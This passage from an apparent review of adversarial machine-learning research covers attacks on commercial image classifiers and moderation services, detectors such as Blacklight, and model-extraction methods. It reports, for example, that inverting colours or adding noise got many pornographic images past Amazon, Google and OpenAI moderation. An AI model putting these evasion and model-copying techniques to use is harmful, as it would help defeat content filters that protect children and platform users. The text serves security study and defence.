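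The time per image also matters less if an attacker can reuse the result. Kaznacheev and colleagues used 10,000 to 20,000 queries to optimise a single printed patch designed to work across different videos and wearers. They queried a local copy of ArcFace, a published face-recognition model, so no provider's limits applied. They did not test the patch on a commercial service.

### Compression, detection and visible change

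An attack can succeed by the mathematical definition and still be useless in practice. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) examined whether altered images survive JPEG compression, whether software can detect them, and whether people notice the changes. In the experiments, a public image network replaced the remote service, and the attacks used its confidence scores to try to make it label photographs of cats as "dog".

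The researchers compared SimBA and the Square Attack with SimBA-DCT, which adds wave-like patterns instead of changing single pixels, and with their own attack, ECLIPSE, which smooths its changes. An image counted as surviving compression if its score for "dog" fell by less than 0.05. For the detection test, they trained a classifier to separate altered from unaltered images by their mixture of coarse and fine patterns. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random altered image as more suspicious than a random unaltered one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They also asked 127 people to rate images from 0 ("not altered") to 3 ("very much visible").

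| Attack | Survived JPEG | Detector's AUC | Rated unaltered or slightly altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 18.67% | 0.50 | 62.55% |
| Square Attack | 15.33% | 0.96 | 8.94% |
| SimBA | 2.00% | 0.63 | 27.23% |
| SimBA-DCT | 1.33% | 0.73 | 82.34% |

No attack did well on every measure. JPEG compression most reliably removed the changes that people found hardest to see. Panebianco and colleagues think the Square Attack and ECLIPSE survived more often because their changes are coarser, which is consistent with how JPEG rounds away fine patterns. ECLIPSE's lead over the Square Attack is small, at 28 images to 23 if the percentages refer to the 150 images per attack used in the detection test.

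The paper's conclusion gives a much higher success rate for ECLIPSE, 89% after compression. Success here means that an image's "dog" score fell by less than 0.3. ECLIPSE stops as soon as the score passes 0.5, so an image could start at 0.51, lose 0.29 and end at 0.22, and the network might well return a different label. The 18.67% figure is a better guide to how many altered images kept the "dog" label after compression.

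The columns of the table also describe different sets of images. Panebianco and colleagues allowed changes of 0.1 in the compression and detection tests but only 0.05 in the survey. Nobody rated the stronger alterations, which would presumably have been easier to see, so the study does not show that any one image passed all three tests.

The survey also casts doubt on ε as a measure of visibility. More than half the participants called the Square Attack's changes "very much visible" at an ε of 0.05, the limit Wu and his co-authors used. The participants were probably mostly students and under 30. Those who had never heard of adversarial examples were more suspicious of every picture, including the unaltered ones.

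ECLIPSE needed a median of 8,125 queries per image, which would take between 68 minutes and four and a half hours if sent one at a time. Sending that many queries about the same image could also attract the provider's attention.

### Adversarial training

A provider can try to make the model itself harder to fool. In adversarial training, engineers attack their own model while they train it and teach it the correct labels for the altered images. For n training images with correct labels, they look for parameters θ that solve

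$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\Delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L_\theta(x_i+\Delta_i,y_i)$$

The inner part finds the most damaging permitted change to each image, and the outer part adjusts the model to reduce the damage. Engineers cannot find that change exactly for a large network, so they approximate it with a few steps of a white-box attack. With ten steps, each round of training takes about eleven times the usual computing.

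Researchers disagree about how well adversarial training works. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) included it in a list of defences and noted that later attacks had defeated nearly all of them. In *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Ali, Azad and colleagues call it the most successful defence so far against both white-box and black-box attacks, but add that its results on standard tests still need to improve. Both assessments can be right, since a defence may lower an attack's success rate without bringing it close to zero.

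The training also covers only changes of up to ε per pixel value, so it does not guarantee protection against larger changes like the dots on the gory poster.

### Detectors that look for similar queries

Another defence monitors queries instead of changing the model. An attacker who is refining one picture has to send many slightly different versions of it, whereas ordinary customers mostly send unrelated pictures. Li and colleagues found that consecutive attack queries were, on average, 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of ImageNet photographs.

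A stateful defence is a detector that keeps a record of past queries. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) lists its usual parts as the classifier, a program that reduces each image to a few characteristic features, a store of features from earlier queries, and a similarity threshold. The service can reject a new query, or ban the account that sent it, if the query is more similar to a stored one than the threshold allows.

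Comparing each new image with all earlier ones is difficult at scale. Li and colleagues needed 23 minutes to compare a single ImageNet-sized image with a million earlier ones pixel by pixel. Their detector, Blacklight, compares short fingerprints instead. It rounds the brightness values coarsely, so that most tiny changes disappear, and lays the values in one long row. It then cuts the row into overlapping strips and turns each strip into a hash, a number that changes completely if anything in the strip changes. It keeps 50 of these hashes as the fingerprint and counts how many also appear in each stored fingerprint.

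A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, which form 3,053 overlapping strips of 20 consecutive values. Changing one value affects at most 20 strips, less than 1% of them, so two versions of an image that differ in one value usually share almost all of their 50 hashes. Unrelated photographs usually share few or none. Blacklight mixes a secret number into the hashes so that outsiders cannot predict which ones it will select.

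In tests on four sets of images, Blacklight detected all five attacks that Li and colleagues tried, usually within two to six queries. It needed more queries, though fewer than 40 on average, to detect the Boundary Attack, which starts from a picture that already has the wrong label. When Blacklight rejected every query it flagged, no attack succeeded, even if the attacker kept switching accounts. An earlier detector had let through 78% to 100% of such persistent attacks.

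### False alarms

These results depend on harmless queries being different from one another. Li and colleagues prove that Blacklight makes few mistakes when harmless pairs differ far more than attack pairs do, and suggest using the model's training data to set the threshold. A lower threshold catches more attack queries but also flags more harmless ones. Training photographs are a poor guide to the queries of customers who send near-duplicates, such as frames from a security camera or several pictures of the same room. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) makes a similar objection to any detector that compares queries one pair at a time, since harmless queries can be very similar.

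Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, tested the Blacklight detector by hiding attack queries among 5,000 unrelated images and 2,000 stills from video cameras. With its default settings on ImageNet, Blacklight caught an average of 91% of the attack queries, but its false-alarm rate was 42%, mostly because of the camera stills. When they tuned it for the best overall accuracy, the false alarms disappeared, but it caught only 54% of the attack queries.

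The 42% false-alarm rate is hard to apply to a real service. Lee and colleagues define the rate in one place as the share of harmless queries that the detector flags, and in another as the share of flagged queries that are harmless. The figure also depends on the proportion of camera stills, which they chose. Even a far lower rate could cause trouble. CoStar, a property company that uses Rekognition, processes more than 150,000 images a day. If 100 of those belonged to an attack and the detector wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would raise about 1,500 false alarms a day, and at least 93% of its alarms would be wrong.

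Checking each account separately would reduce accidental matches, but attackers can avoid detection by spreading their queries over many accounts. A store shared by all customers prevents this but creates another source of false alarms, because two marketplaces may well screen the same product photograph.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the service does next. Li and colleagues prefer rejecting single queries to banning accounts, partly because an occasional rejection hardly harms an honest customer. That reasoning is less convincing for a security firm whose camera frames all look alike. Ali and colleagues describe a newer detector, AdvQDet, that answers a flagged query with the label of the most similar stored image. If the match is accidental, an honest customer receives a wrong label with no warning. AdvQDet's designers did not report how often it raises false alarms.

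Lee and colleagues try to reduce false alarms by adding a second check. Once their detector has collected at least 15 similar queries, it tests whether the classifier's scores for them are correlated over time. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores tend to drift, while the scores for harmless stills should vary without a pattern. With this check, the detector caught 100% (rounded to the nearest percentage point) of the attack queries in the ImageNet test, with a false-alarm rate of 6%.

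Real video might also drift, for example when someone walks slowly towards a camera. In the main test, Lee and colleagues shuffled the stills, which would have hidden any such trend. They also tested 100 sequences of successive stills and flagged none, which is reassuring but covers only a small range of camera footage.

On ImageNet, the detector needed an average of 45 queries to identify an attack, which is slow given that some attacks reported in 2026 succeed within a few dozen. Liu and colleagues also report that Blacklight had a 0% detection rate against their 2026 attack.

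## Evasion tests on live commercial services

A test on a live service covers the models and software that customers use, but researchers lose the control that a replica gives them. Most published tests report high success rates, but papers define success so differently that the same service can look robust in one and weak in another.

### The tests of 2019

Li, Ji and colleagues (2019; not the Li who led the Blacklight paper), in *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*, tested the image-screening services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Baidu and Alibaba. They collected 100 images each of pornography, violence and politicians, although not every provider offered all three detectors. They first sent each image unaltered and kept only those that the service flagged. Baidu flagged 95 of the pornographic images and Microsoft 54, while Google flagged 30 of the violent ones. An attack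 succeeded only if it completely reversed the service's answer, so lowering Google's rating from "very likely" to "likely" did not count.

Ordinary image processing, such as adding noise or changing the brightness, got every eligible pornographic image past all five providers. For some of these alterations, however, the researchers kept increasing the strength until the classification changed, so a 100% success rate means that every image got through at some strength. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the brightness changes needed for high success rates greatly reduced image quality.

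Their other attacks concentrated on the person or face in the picture, which a separate program located automatically. The paper's abstract gives these attacks a success rate of over 90%, but in the detailed results, at least one of them exceeded 90% in only three of the 11 combinations of provider and content. Against Alibaba's pornography detector, the best one succeeded on 36% of images.

Li and colleagues also tested Baidu's animal classifier on 100 photographs. Turning the whole background black or white produced a wrong label for 40% of them, even though the animal was unchanged. Doubling the brightness values of the background produced no errors, so the classifier was not already mislabeling those photographs. It was evidently using the background as well as the animal.

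Goodman and Wei (2019), in *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*, tested the general labelling services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai. They altered 100 photographs of cats and counted a success whenever the top label was not "cat". With the right settings, noise, rotation and colour changes succeeded on 54% of the photographs at Amazon and on 98% to 100% at the other three. Blending the cat with a second picture succeeded on at least 98% of the photographs on all four services, though in the strongest blends the cat was only a small part of the final image. Goodman and Wei guessed that Amazon's service did better on the simpler alterations because it cleaned up images before classifying them.

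Microsoft's service recognised only 58 of the unaltered cat images, as in Goodman's later transfer experiments. This doesn't affect a success rate of 100%, because all 58 must have lost their label too.

The services have changed since these tests. Amazon had no detector for violent images in 2019, according to Li and colleagues, but its Rekognition service now returns labels for graphic violence and self-harm. The old figures, which show that simple alterations worked at the time, are therefore a poor guide to how often they would work today.

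### An attack with about 20 queries per image

The label-only attack of Liu and colleagues starts with a pattern derived from the photograph and refines it by flipping groups of signs. They tested it on the labelling services of Google, Imagga, Tencent and Baidu, using photographs drawn at random from ImageNet. They compared it only with ADBA, the strongest competing attack in their earlier experiments, because commercial queries were expensive. The table shows the results when no pixel value could change by more than ε = 0.05. "Dynamic" is the version of the new attack that chooses the coarseness of the starting pattern separately for each image.

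| Service | ADBA: success | ADBA: average queries | Dynamic: success | Dynamic: average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 53% | 28 | 100% | 19 |
| Imagga | 83% | 105 | 100% | 20 |
| Tencent | 33% | 26 | 75% | 20 |
| Baidu | 65% | 26 | 90% | 20 |

At ε = 0.1, the dynamic version succeeded on 97% to 100% of images, with an average of 16 queries. Choosing the starting pattern takes about 15 queries on an ordinary network, which leaves very few for refining it, so the starting pattern must have been almost enough by itself on most images.

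These rates are higher than the local experiments would suggest. The same attack changed only 55% of labels within 50 queries on a ResNet-50 network, so Google's and Imagga's live services appear to be easier to fool than a bare network. One would expect them to be harder to fool, since Wu and colleagues had found that two of the three attacks they tried became less effective when images passed through realistic processing.

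Part of the explanation may be how Liu and colleagues count successes. Their definition includes any top label that differs from the photograph's correct label, even a near-synonym. This works well for a local ImageNet network, which must choose from 1,000 fixed labels. A commercial service has its own vocabulary, and several of its labels can fit one picture. For instance, Google's sample answer for a street scene includes both "Street" and "Alley". An alteration that put "Alley" first would count as a success, even though the service had recognised the scene both times.

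Differences between label sets can also make a service appear wrong before any attack. ImageNet distinguishes tabby cats from Egyptian cats, so a service that returns "cat" is correct but does not match the ImageNet label. A literal comparison would count the unaltered photograph as a successful attack.

The advantage over ADBA is more convincing than the success rates, because both attacks were tested on the same services and their successes were presumably counted the same way. ADBA's results also limit how much of the success rates synonyms can explain, since ADBA should have succeeded on more than 53% of photographs if Google's top label changed at the slightest disturbance.

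### Images that the service already gets wrong

Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, report how often four Chinese services labeled images correctly before and after an attack. They altered the images using surrogate models, changing each pixel value by up to 16/255 of the full range. Their method searches for alterations that still work when the image shifts slightly, on the theory that these depend less on the surrogate's quirks.

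The services often mislabeled images even without an attack. Tencent's labeled only 47.0% of the unaltered images correctly, so if every wrong label counted as a successful attack, the success rate would be 53.0% before any image was altered.

A fairer measure is the share of correct answers that the attack destroyed. If a is the accuracy before the attack and b the accuracy after it, that share is at least

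$$\frac{a-b}{a}$$

It is a minimum because an alteration might also correct some wrong answers, and it would then have to spoil more correct ones to produce the same total. The last two columns below show both measures for the results of Niu and colleagues.

| Service | Correct before | Correct after | Wrong after, all images | Correct answers lost, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 81.3% | 15.7% | 84.3% | 80.7% |
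| Tencent | 47.0% | 13.9% | 86.1% | 70.4% |
| Baidu | 48.5% | 10.9% | 89.1% | 77.5% |
| Huawei | 64.3% | 21.7% | 78.3% | 66.3% |

The attack was effective by either measure, but the services rank differently under each. Alibaba's ranks third by total wrong answers and first by correct answers lost. Its accuracy was high before the attack, so it had more correct answers to lose.

In Liu and colleagues' test, ADBA succeeded on 33% of photographs against Tencent's service, whereas in the other study the service got 53% wrong without any attack. Liu and colleagues therefore probably excluded photographs that the service had mislabelled from the start, or used a looser standard for matching labels. This inference is tentative because the two groups may have tested different Tencent products.

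Niu and colleagues also sent altered images to five general-purpose AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Average accuracy fell from 79.2% to 47.5%, a loss of about 40% of the correct answers, compared with about 74% for the four labelling services. Alterations computed on small image networks could thus mislead much larger systems, though less often. Newer models have since replaced those tested, which included GPT-4o.

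### The 2026 audit of moderation services

A moderation service that misses pornography can expose children to it. In July 2026, Alecci and colleagues published an audit of three such services: Amazon Rekognition, Google SafeSearch and OpenAI's omni-moderation. They compared the services on 1,000 pornographic images drawn at random from a collection of more than 500,000. They had calculated that about 665 images would be enough to estimate a percentage to within five percentage points at 99% confidence.

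Whether an image was eligible depended on the service's own result for the unaltered version, so a disagreement between a provider's policy and the collection's labels could not count as a successful attack. The researchers applied seven simple alterations. Three were fixed: turning the image grey, inverting its colours, and swapping its colour channels. The other four, two kinds of blur and two kinds of noise, could be adjusted in strength. None of the seven used the service's results to refine the image.

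The table gives the results for the fixed alterations, with the number of images worked out from the published percentages. The column headings show how many of the 1,000 images each service flagged before any alteration.

| Alteration | Amazon (962 flagged) | Google (985 flagged) | OpenAI (912 flagged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted colours | 423 (43.97%) | 62 (6.29%) | 74 (8.11%) |
| Grey | 17 (1.77%) | 11 (1.12%) | 38 (4.17%) |
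| Swapped colour channels | 30 (3.12%) | 8 (0.81%) | 12 (1.32%) |

Chance could explain the gap between Google and OpenAI on colour-inverted images at this sample size, but not the gap between either of them and Amazon. The paper does not explain why Amazon's service did badly on colour-inverted images but well on grey ones.

These rates leave out the images that each service missed before they were altered. If the services still missed those images after the colours were inverted, Amazon's would let through 461 of the 1,000 altered images, Google's 77 and OpenAI's 162. OpenAI's total would be about twice Google's, even though the rates for the two are close.

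The audit was partly meant to test whether services built on large general-purpose models are more robust than older classifiers. OpenAI's service, which the company describes as built on GPT-4o, did worse than Google's on all three fixed alterations and worse than Amazon's on grey images, so this design does not guarantee robustness. The audit cannot show whether the design makes any difference, because Amazon and Google do not disclose enough about how their services are built.

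### From scores to yes or no

OpenAI's service returns its own yes-or-no decision, but Alecci and colleagues had to set rules for interpreting Google's and Amazon's answers. The Amazon rule is harder to evade. An image passes it only if the service returns no moderation labels, whereas an image passes the Google rule once its highest rating drops from "likely" to "possible". A lenient rule therefore cannot explain Amazon's 423 failures on inverted images. Those images had no labels, so they would also pass any other rule based on the same labels. Google's 62 failures are less certain, because a customer who blocked images rated "possible" might have stopped some of them.

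### The image-similarity threshold

Alecci and colleagues limited how much noise and blur could damage an image by using MS-SSIM, a similarity score that compares brightness, contrast and structure in small regions of two images at several levels of detail. Identical images score 1. Limiting the settings themselves would not allow a fair comparison, because a blur radius and a proportion of dots have different scales.

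For each image x and alteration T, they chose a minimum score τ and kept the strongest tested version that still reached it:

$$\epsilon_\tau(x)=\max\{\epsilon:\text{MS-SSIM}(x,T_\epsilon(x))\ge\tau\}$$

Here ε is the strength of the alteration, not a limit on each pixel as before. At τ = 0.6, scattering black and white dots got 45.53% of flagged images (about 438) past Amazon's service, 31.68% (about 312) past Google's and 30.37% (about 277) past OpenAI's. Amazon's failure rate was seven times Google's for inverted colours but only 1.4 times Google's for dots, so the type of alteration strongly affects how the providers compare.

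The test counts only the strongest permitted version of each image, so an attack counts as a failure if that version does not pass, even if a weaker one would have. An attacker who tried several strengths might do better.

The similarity score is also a substitute for human judgement. Alecci and colleagues describe the altered content as recognisable but report no survey of viewers. Inverted images were exempt from the threshold, although a viewer can restore one by inverting it again.

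### Other kinds of content

Alecci and colleagues also tested OpenAI's free service on the sexual, violent and self-harm categories of UnsafeBench, a collection of images sorted by type of harm. The service flagged 704 of the 3,010 unaltered images. It did not necessarily miss the rest, since the collection includes safe images. Inverting the colours got 244 of the 704 (34.66%) past the service, compared with 8.11% of the pornographic images in the main test. Averaged over all the alterations, self-harm images got through most often and violent images least often.

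One possible reason for the difference is that the pornographic images were more blatant. An image that scores far above the service's cut-off can lose more of its score than a borderline image before falling below the cut-off. The paper does not report the scores needed to test this.

The third collection, Hateful Memes, contains pictures whose meaning can depend on the words printed on them. The service flagged 1,337 of 11,605 memes, and inverting the colours got 287 of those (21.47%) through. OpenAI's documentation limits its hate category to text inputs, and Alecci and colleagues had dropped the hate category from UnsafeBench for that reason. The service presumably flagged most of the 1,337 memes for something else, such as violence. The result therefore reveals little about how well the service detects hateful memes, though the researchers present it as evidence about content that requires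 reading text and image together.

In a final test, the researchers removed the similarity limit and looked for the weakest alteration that changed OpenAI's answer. All 912 flagged pornographic images got through at some strength of one type of noise, and about 86% got through with the least effective blur. For both types of noise, the typical image got through at less than half the maximum strength tested. But without the similarity limit, some of the images that got through may have been too damaged for anyone to want to post.

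### Why the success rates cannot be ranked

The five studies measured different things, as the table shows.

| Study | Task | Images counted | What counts as success | Limit on the alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Screening | Those already flagged | Answer completely reversed | For some attacks, strength rose until the answer changed |
| Goodman and Wei | Labelling | All 100 cats | Top label is not "cat" | Chosen settings |
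| Niu and colleagues | Labelling | All images | None defined; they report remaining accuracy | About 0.063 per pixel value |
| Liu and colleagues | Labelling | Random ImageNet photographs | Top label differs from the correct one | 0.05 or 0.1 per pixel value |
| Alecci and colleagues | Screening | Those already flagged | "Unsafe" becomes "safe" | Fixed alteration or minimum similarity, except in the final test |

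Comparing Amazon's 2019 and 2026 results directly would give a misleading picture of improvement because the tests differed. In 2019, image processing got 100% of eligible pornographic images past its service, but attackers could choose among several alterations and increase their strength. In 2026, the most effective fixed alteration got 44% past in a single attempt. When Alecci and colleagues let the strength rise without limit, OpenAI's service also failed on 100% of the images.

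The ranking of providers also varies between tests. Amazon's labelling service held up best against simple alterations in 2019, but its moderation service did worst on inverted colours in 2026. The two services perform different tasks, so the reversal does not show that Amazon's technology got worse.

Comparisons within a single study are more reliable. When researchers send the same images to several services in the same period, differences in the results reflect the services and the rules for reading their answers. To measure change over time, researchers would have to repeat an old test with the same images, alterations and counting rule, which none of these five studies did.

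### What a changed answer means for a customer

All five groups sent images to the provider's interface, not to a customer's website, so their results leave out whatever the customer does before and after calling the interface. A marketplace might resize the photograph first, use a stricter threshold, or have staff look at listings from new sellers.

Changing the top label may do no harm, because labelling services usually return several labels. If a photo library stores all of them, a search for "cat" can still find a cat photo whose top label is now "blanket", as long as "cat" remains lower in the list. Neither Goodman and Wei nor Liu and colleagues count how often the correct label remained.

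For moderation, the harm depends on how many people try to evade the filter. Suppose a site receives 1,000 pornographic uploads a day and screens them with Rekognition, and that the service performs as it did in the audit. It would miss about 38 with no attack. If one uploader in 100 inverted the colours, about four more images would get through, so ordinary mistakes would matter far more than evasion. If half did, about 210 more would get through. None of the studies estimates the share of uploaders who try to evade filters on real sites, and it could rise quickly once a working trick became known.

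The attacks also differ in how much effort and information they require. Inverting the colours takes one attempt and no feedback. The attack by Liu and colleagues requires about 20 queries to the service per image, which would mean about 20 uploads on a site that shows only whether it accepted a picture. An uploader who tested on a separate account instead would first have to know which provider and which threshold the site used.

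### Layered moderation

Alecci and colleagues recommend a layered process that combines different signals, is tested regularly with realistic alterations, and passes uncertain or high-risk images to another classifier or a human reviewer. They also point out that uploaders have an advantage, because they can alter thousands of images automatically at almost no cost, while every extra check requires money or time from the platform.

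The audit supports this advice by showing that each service fails when used alone. It did not test a layered system, so it does not estimate how much the extra layers would help.

A second moderation service would help most if it failed on different images. Amazon's service let through about 44% of the images it had previously flagged once they were inverted, and Google's let through about 6%. Both would miss roughly 3% if their failures were unrelated, or about 6% if every image that got past Google's service also got past Amazon's. Alecci and colleagues sent the same 1,000 images to both services, so they could have measured the overlap, but the paper does not report it. Blocking every image that either service flags would also block the harmless images that either one flags by mistake.

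Some alterations, such as colour inversion, are easy to counter. Inverting a negative restores the original, so a platform could submit each upload twice, once as received and once with its colours inverted, and one of the two requests would contain the original picture. This would double the bill, and none of these studies measured how often the negative of a harmless photograph sets off a false alarm.

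Noise is harder to reverse, though filters can remove some of it. Goodman and Wei describe a 2017 experiment in which Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran fooled Google's labelling service with random dots, and a noise filter then restored most of the original labels. Goodman and Wei tried a similar defence on a local network that distinguished four kinds of animal. Filtering the inputs and training on altered pictures raised its accuracy from 50% to 95% on dotted images, but only from 25% (chance level) to 40% on blended ones.

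Amazon's service returned no moderation label for the 423 inverted images that got past it, so human review triggered by low confidence scores would not have caught them. The 2019 tests do not show how well reviewers would have done. Alibaba offered manual review of suspicious images, but Li and colleagues excluded the images that its service marked for review.

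## Tests that copy a model or reveal its training data

Researchers can use a classifier's answers to copy the model (model extraction) or to work out whether a particular record was in its training data (membership inference). Both methods target information the owner keeps private, whereas evasion tests are meant to change the classifier's answers.

### How scores give a model away

A classifier computes a confidence score from the input and its parameters. A tester who knows the input and the score can treat the parameters as unknowns and solve for them. The simplest case is logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and an offset b, then converts the total into a probability p. With two inputs,

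$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b)}}\qquad\text{so}\qquad \ln\frac{p}{1-p}=w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b$$

The left side of the second equation is called the log-odds. Suppose a hidden model has weights (2, −1) and an offset of 0.5, and a tester sends it three queries.

| Query | Score returned | Log-odds | Equal to |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | b |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | w₁ + b |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | w₂ + b |

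The first row gives the offset, 0.5. Subtracting it from the other two gives the weights, 2 and −1, so the tester has the whole model.

A model with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough if none of the resulting equations follows from the others. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied a series of two-class models this way with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same label as the originals on every input tested. The number of queries needed depends only on the number of inputs, not on the number of training records.

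Some systems also explain their decisions with a counterfactual, the smallest change to the input that would have produced a different answer. In the example, the nearest point to (0, 0) on the decision boundary is (−0.2, 0.1). The direction from (0, 0) to that point gives the ratio of the weights, and the distance gives the offset relative to them. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a single counterfactual query can recover all of a linear classifier's parameters if the system uses straight-line distance.

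### Rounding the scores or hiding them

Rounding does little to protect the example model. With scores rounded to two decimal places, the tester recovers weights of about 1.95 and −0.98 and an offset of 0.49. The copy's decision boundary has a slope of 1.99 instead of 2, so the two models would disagree on very few inputs. With one decimal place, the slope is 2.21, which is noticeably wrong but still a useful starting point. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five places had no effect on their attack against models with several classes. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still worked far better than one using labels alone.

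With hard labels, the tester has to search for the boundary. The example model gives one label at (0, 0) and the other at (0, 1), and the tester can locate the change between them to within 0.001 in about ten queries. Another ten queries are enough to find a second boundary point at (−0.25, 0), and the line through the two points separates the labels. The search takes about 20 queries in total, instead of three. The tester still cannot learn the scale of the parameters, because weights of (4, −2) and an offset of 1 would produce the same labels.

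A search of this kind took about 2,050 queries on average in experiments by Tramèr and colleagues, 50 times as many as the attack that used scores. A different method, which repeatedly retrained a copy and queried the inputs it was least sure about, reached over 99% agreement with the original model after 827 queries. Amazon charged a hundredth of a cent per prediction at the time, so 2,050 queries would have cost about 20 cents.

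### The tests on BigML and Amazon

Tramèr and colleagues also tried their methods on Amazon Machine Learning and on BigML, a service from a smaller company. Customers of both could upload data, have the platform train a model, and query the model through a prediction API. The researchers targeted only models they had trained in their own accounts.

Amazon used logistic regression. One model sorted images of handwritten digits, each described by 64 numbers, into ten classes. It had 10 × (64 + 1) = 650 parameters, and the researchers recovered it with 650 queries. By default, Amazon grouped numerical inputs into ranges before applying the weights. The researchers found the edges of those ranges by varying one input until the score jumped.

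BigML's models were decision trees, which check the input against a series of conditions and end at a "leaf" with a label and a confidence score. The score does not vary smoothly, so the researchers could not recover the model by solving equations. But different leaves usually have different scores, so a tester can tell them apart. By changing one input at a time and watching for a new leaf, the researchers reconstructed the conditions. BigML also accepted queries with missing values, which let them explore a tree from the top down. This reduced the queries needed for a tree with 26 leaves from 1,722 to 1,150.

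| Service | Model type | Training data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 s |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Census records | 1,485 | 149 s |
| BigML | Decision tree | Credit records | 1,150 | 631 s |
| BigML | Decision tree | Survey on steak | 4,013 | 2,088 s |

All four copies matched the original on 100% of the inputs tested. The Amazon attacks in the table cost 7 and 15 cents. BigML let model owners charge other users for predictions, so anyone planning to make more queries than the attack needed could save money by copying the model first.

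These results are now mainly of historical interest because Amazon no longer accepts new customers for Amazon Machine Learning, and the models tested were much simpler than the image classifiers that cloud providers sell today.

### Why deep networks need a different approach

In a deep network, each layer works on the output of the one before, so the unknown weights multiply one another and the equations have no simple solution. Many sets of parameters also produce identical answers, so a tester cannot learn which set the provider uses. For example, many networks use ReLUs, units that pass on positive totals and turn negative ones into zero. Doubling the weights into a ReLU and halving the weights out of it does not change the network's answers.

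*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes several achievable goals for copying a model. A copy has high accuracy if it is usually right, and high fidelity if it usually gives the same answer as the target, including when the target is wrong. A functionally equivalent copy gives the same output as the target for every possible input. Accuracy and fidelity can differ widely. For example, if a target and its copy choose between two labels and are each right on 80% of pictures, they agree on every picture if they make the same mistakes, but on only 60% if they share none. A competitor who wants a working product needs accuracy, while someone who wants a surrogate model for evasion needs fidelity.

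The usual way to copy an image classifier is to send it many pictures and train a new network on its outputs. Jagielski and colleagues tried this on a network that had been trained on a billion Instagram images. They trained a copy on its outputs for 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, and the correct label was among the copy's top five predictions 94.3% of the time. The figure was 97.2% for the original network and 93.7% for the same type of network trained on ImageNet's own free labels. At a tenth of a cent each, the queries would have cost about $1,300 for an improvement of about 0.6 percentage points over the free labels. They would be worth more to someone copying a pornography detector, because good public labels for that task are harder to find.

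Copies made by retraining also disagree with the target model on some inputs, and more effort may not fix this. In an experiment with pictures of clothing, copies agreed with the target on about 93% of test images, even when they started from the same random weights and were trained on the same examples in the same order. Copies of a house-number classifier in the same paper reached nearly 98%, so 93% is not a general limit.

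An exact copy requires recovering the weights directly. A ReLU network is made up of linear pieces that meet at kinks, where one unit switches on or off. A tester can detect a kink at x by making a small change δ in both directions and computing

$$H=F(x+\delta)+F(x-\delta)-2F(x)$$

The result is zero if all three points lie on the same linear piece, but can be nonzero at a kink. Repeating this for several changes reveals the weights of the unit that switched, apart from their scale and sign. Jagielski and colleagues used differences between neighbouring pieces to recover networks with one hidden layer.

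In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to small image networks whose layout is unknown. (They are not the Liu and colleagues who attacked commercial labelling services.) Each unit in a convolutional layer looks at only a small patch of the image, so its recovered weights are zero everywhere else. The size and spacing of the patches reveal how the layer is built. Recovering one network in full took about 1.5 million queries and less than three minutes. The method also worked with hard labels on the networks they tested.

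Those networks had only two or three convolutional layers, whereas ResNet-152 has 152 layers. When the attack uses scores, it needs the network's raw outputs, before they are converted to percentages. It also relies on very fine changes to the input, which JPEG compression and 8-bit pixels would erase. These are bigger obstacles than money or time, since 1.5 million queries would cost about $1,500 at a tenth of a cent each and take 14 hours at Google's default rate limit.

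### Copies of live image services

Approximate copying works on commercial classifiers. In *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2023) copied facial-emotion classifiers from Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++. They sent each service pictures from public research collections and trained networks on the scores it returned. The table shows how often one copy of Microsoft's classifier agreed with the original.

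| Queries | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| 256 | 68.9% |
| 1,024 | 77.4% |
| 4,096 | 81.4% |
| 8,192 | 83.3% |
| About 12,200 | 84.4% |

Most of the agreement came from the first few hundred queries. Some of it may not reflect successful copying, because a copy that always answered "happy" would agree with the service on every face the service called happy. With the same pictures, a copy of Amazon's classifier reached only 63.5%. Liang and colleagues think this is partly because Amazon used eight emotion labels instead of the usual seven. Microsoft has since withdrawn its emotion classifier.

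The copies sometimes reproduced the services' errors. On a set of posed, exaggerated expressions, the copy of Amazon's classifier had its highest fidelity and its lowest accuracy. Liang and colleagues also cite CloudLeak, an earlier study that reported over 82% fidelity for copies of Microsoft and Clarifai classifiers, on tasks that included recognising flowers and "not safe for work" images.

More elaborate strategies helped less than laboratory studies had suggested. Choosing the most informative pictures to send often made the copy slightly worse. Adding unlabelled pictures to the training data raised fidelity by about one percentage point for Microsoft's service and about five for Amazon's. Copies of Amazon's classifier agreed with the service on only about a fifth of the images altered to fool the copies, so they would be poor tools for designing images that fool the service.

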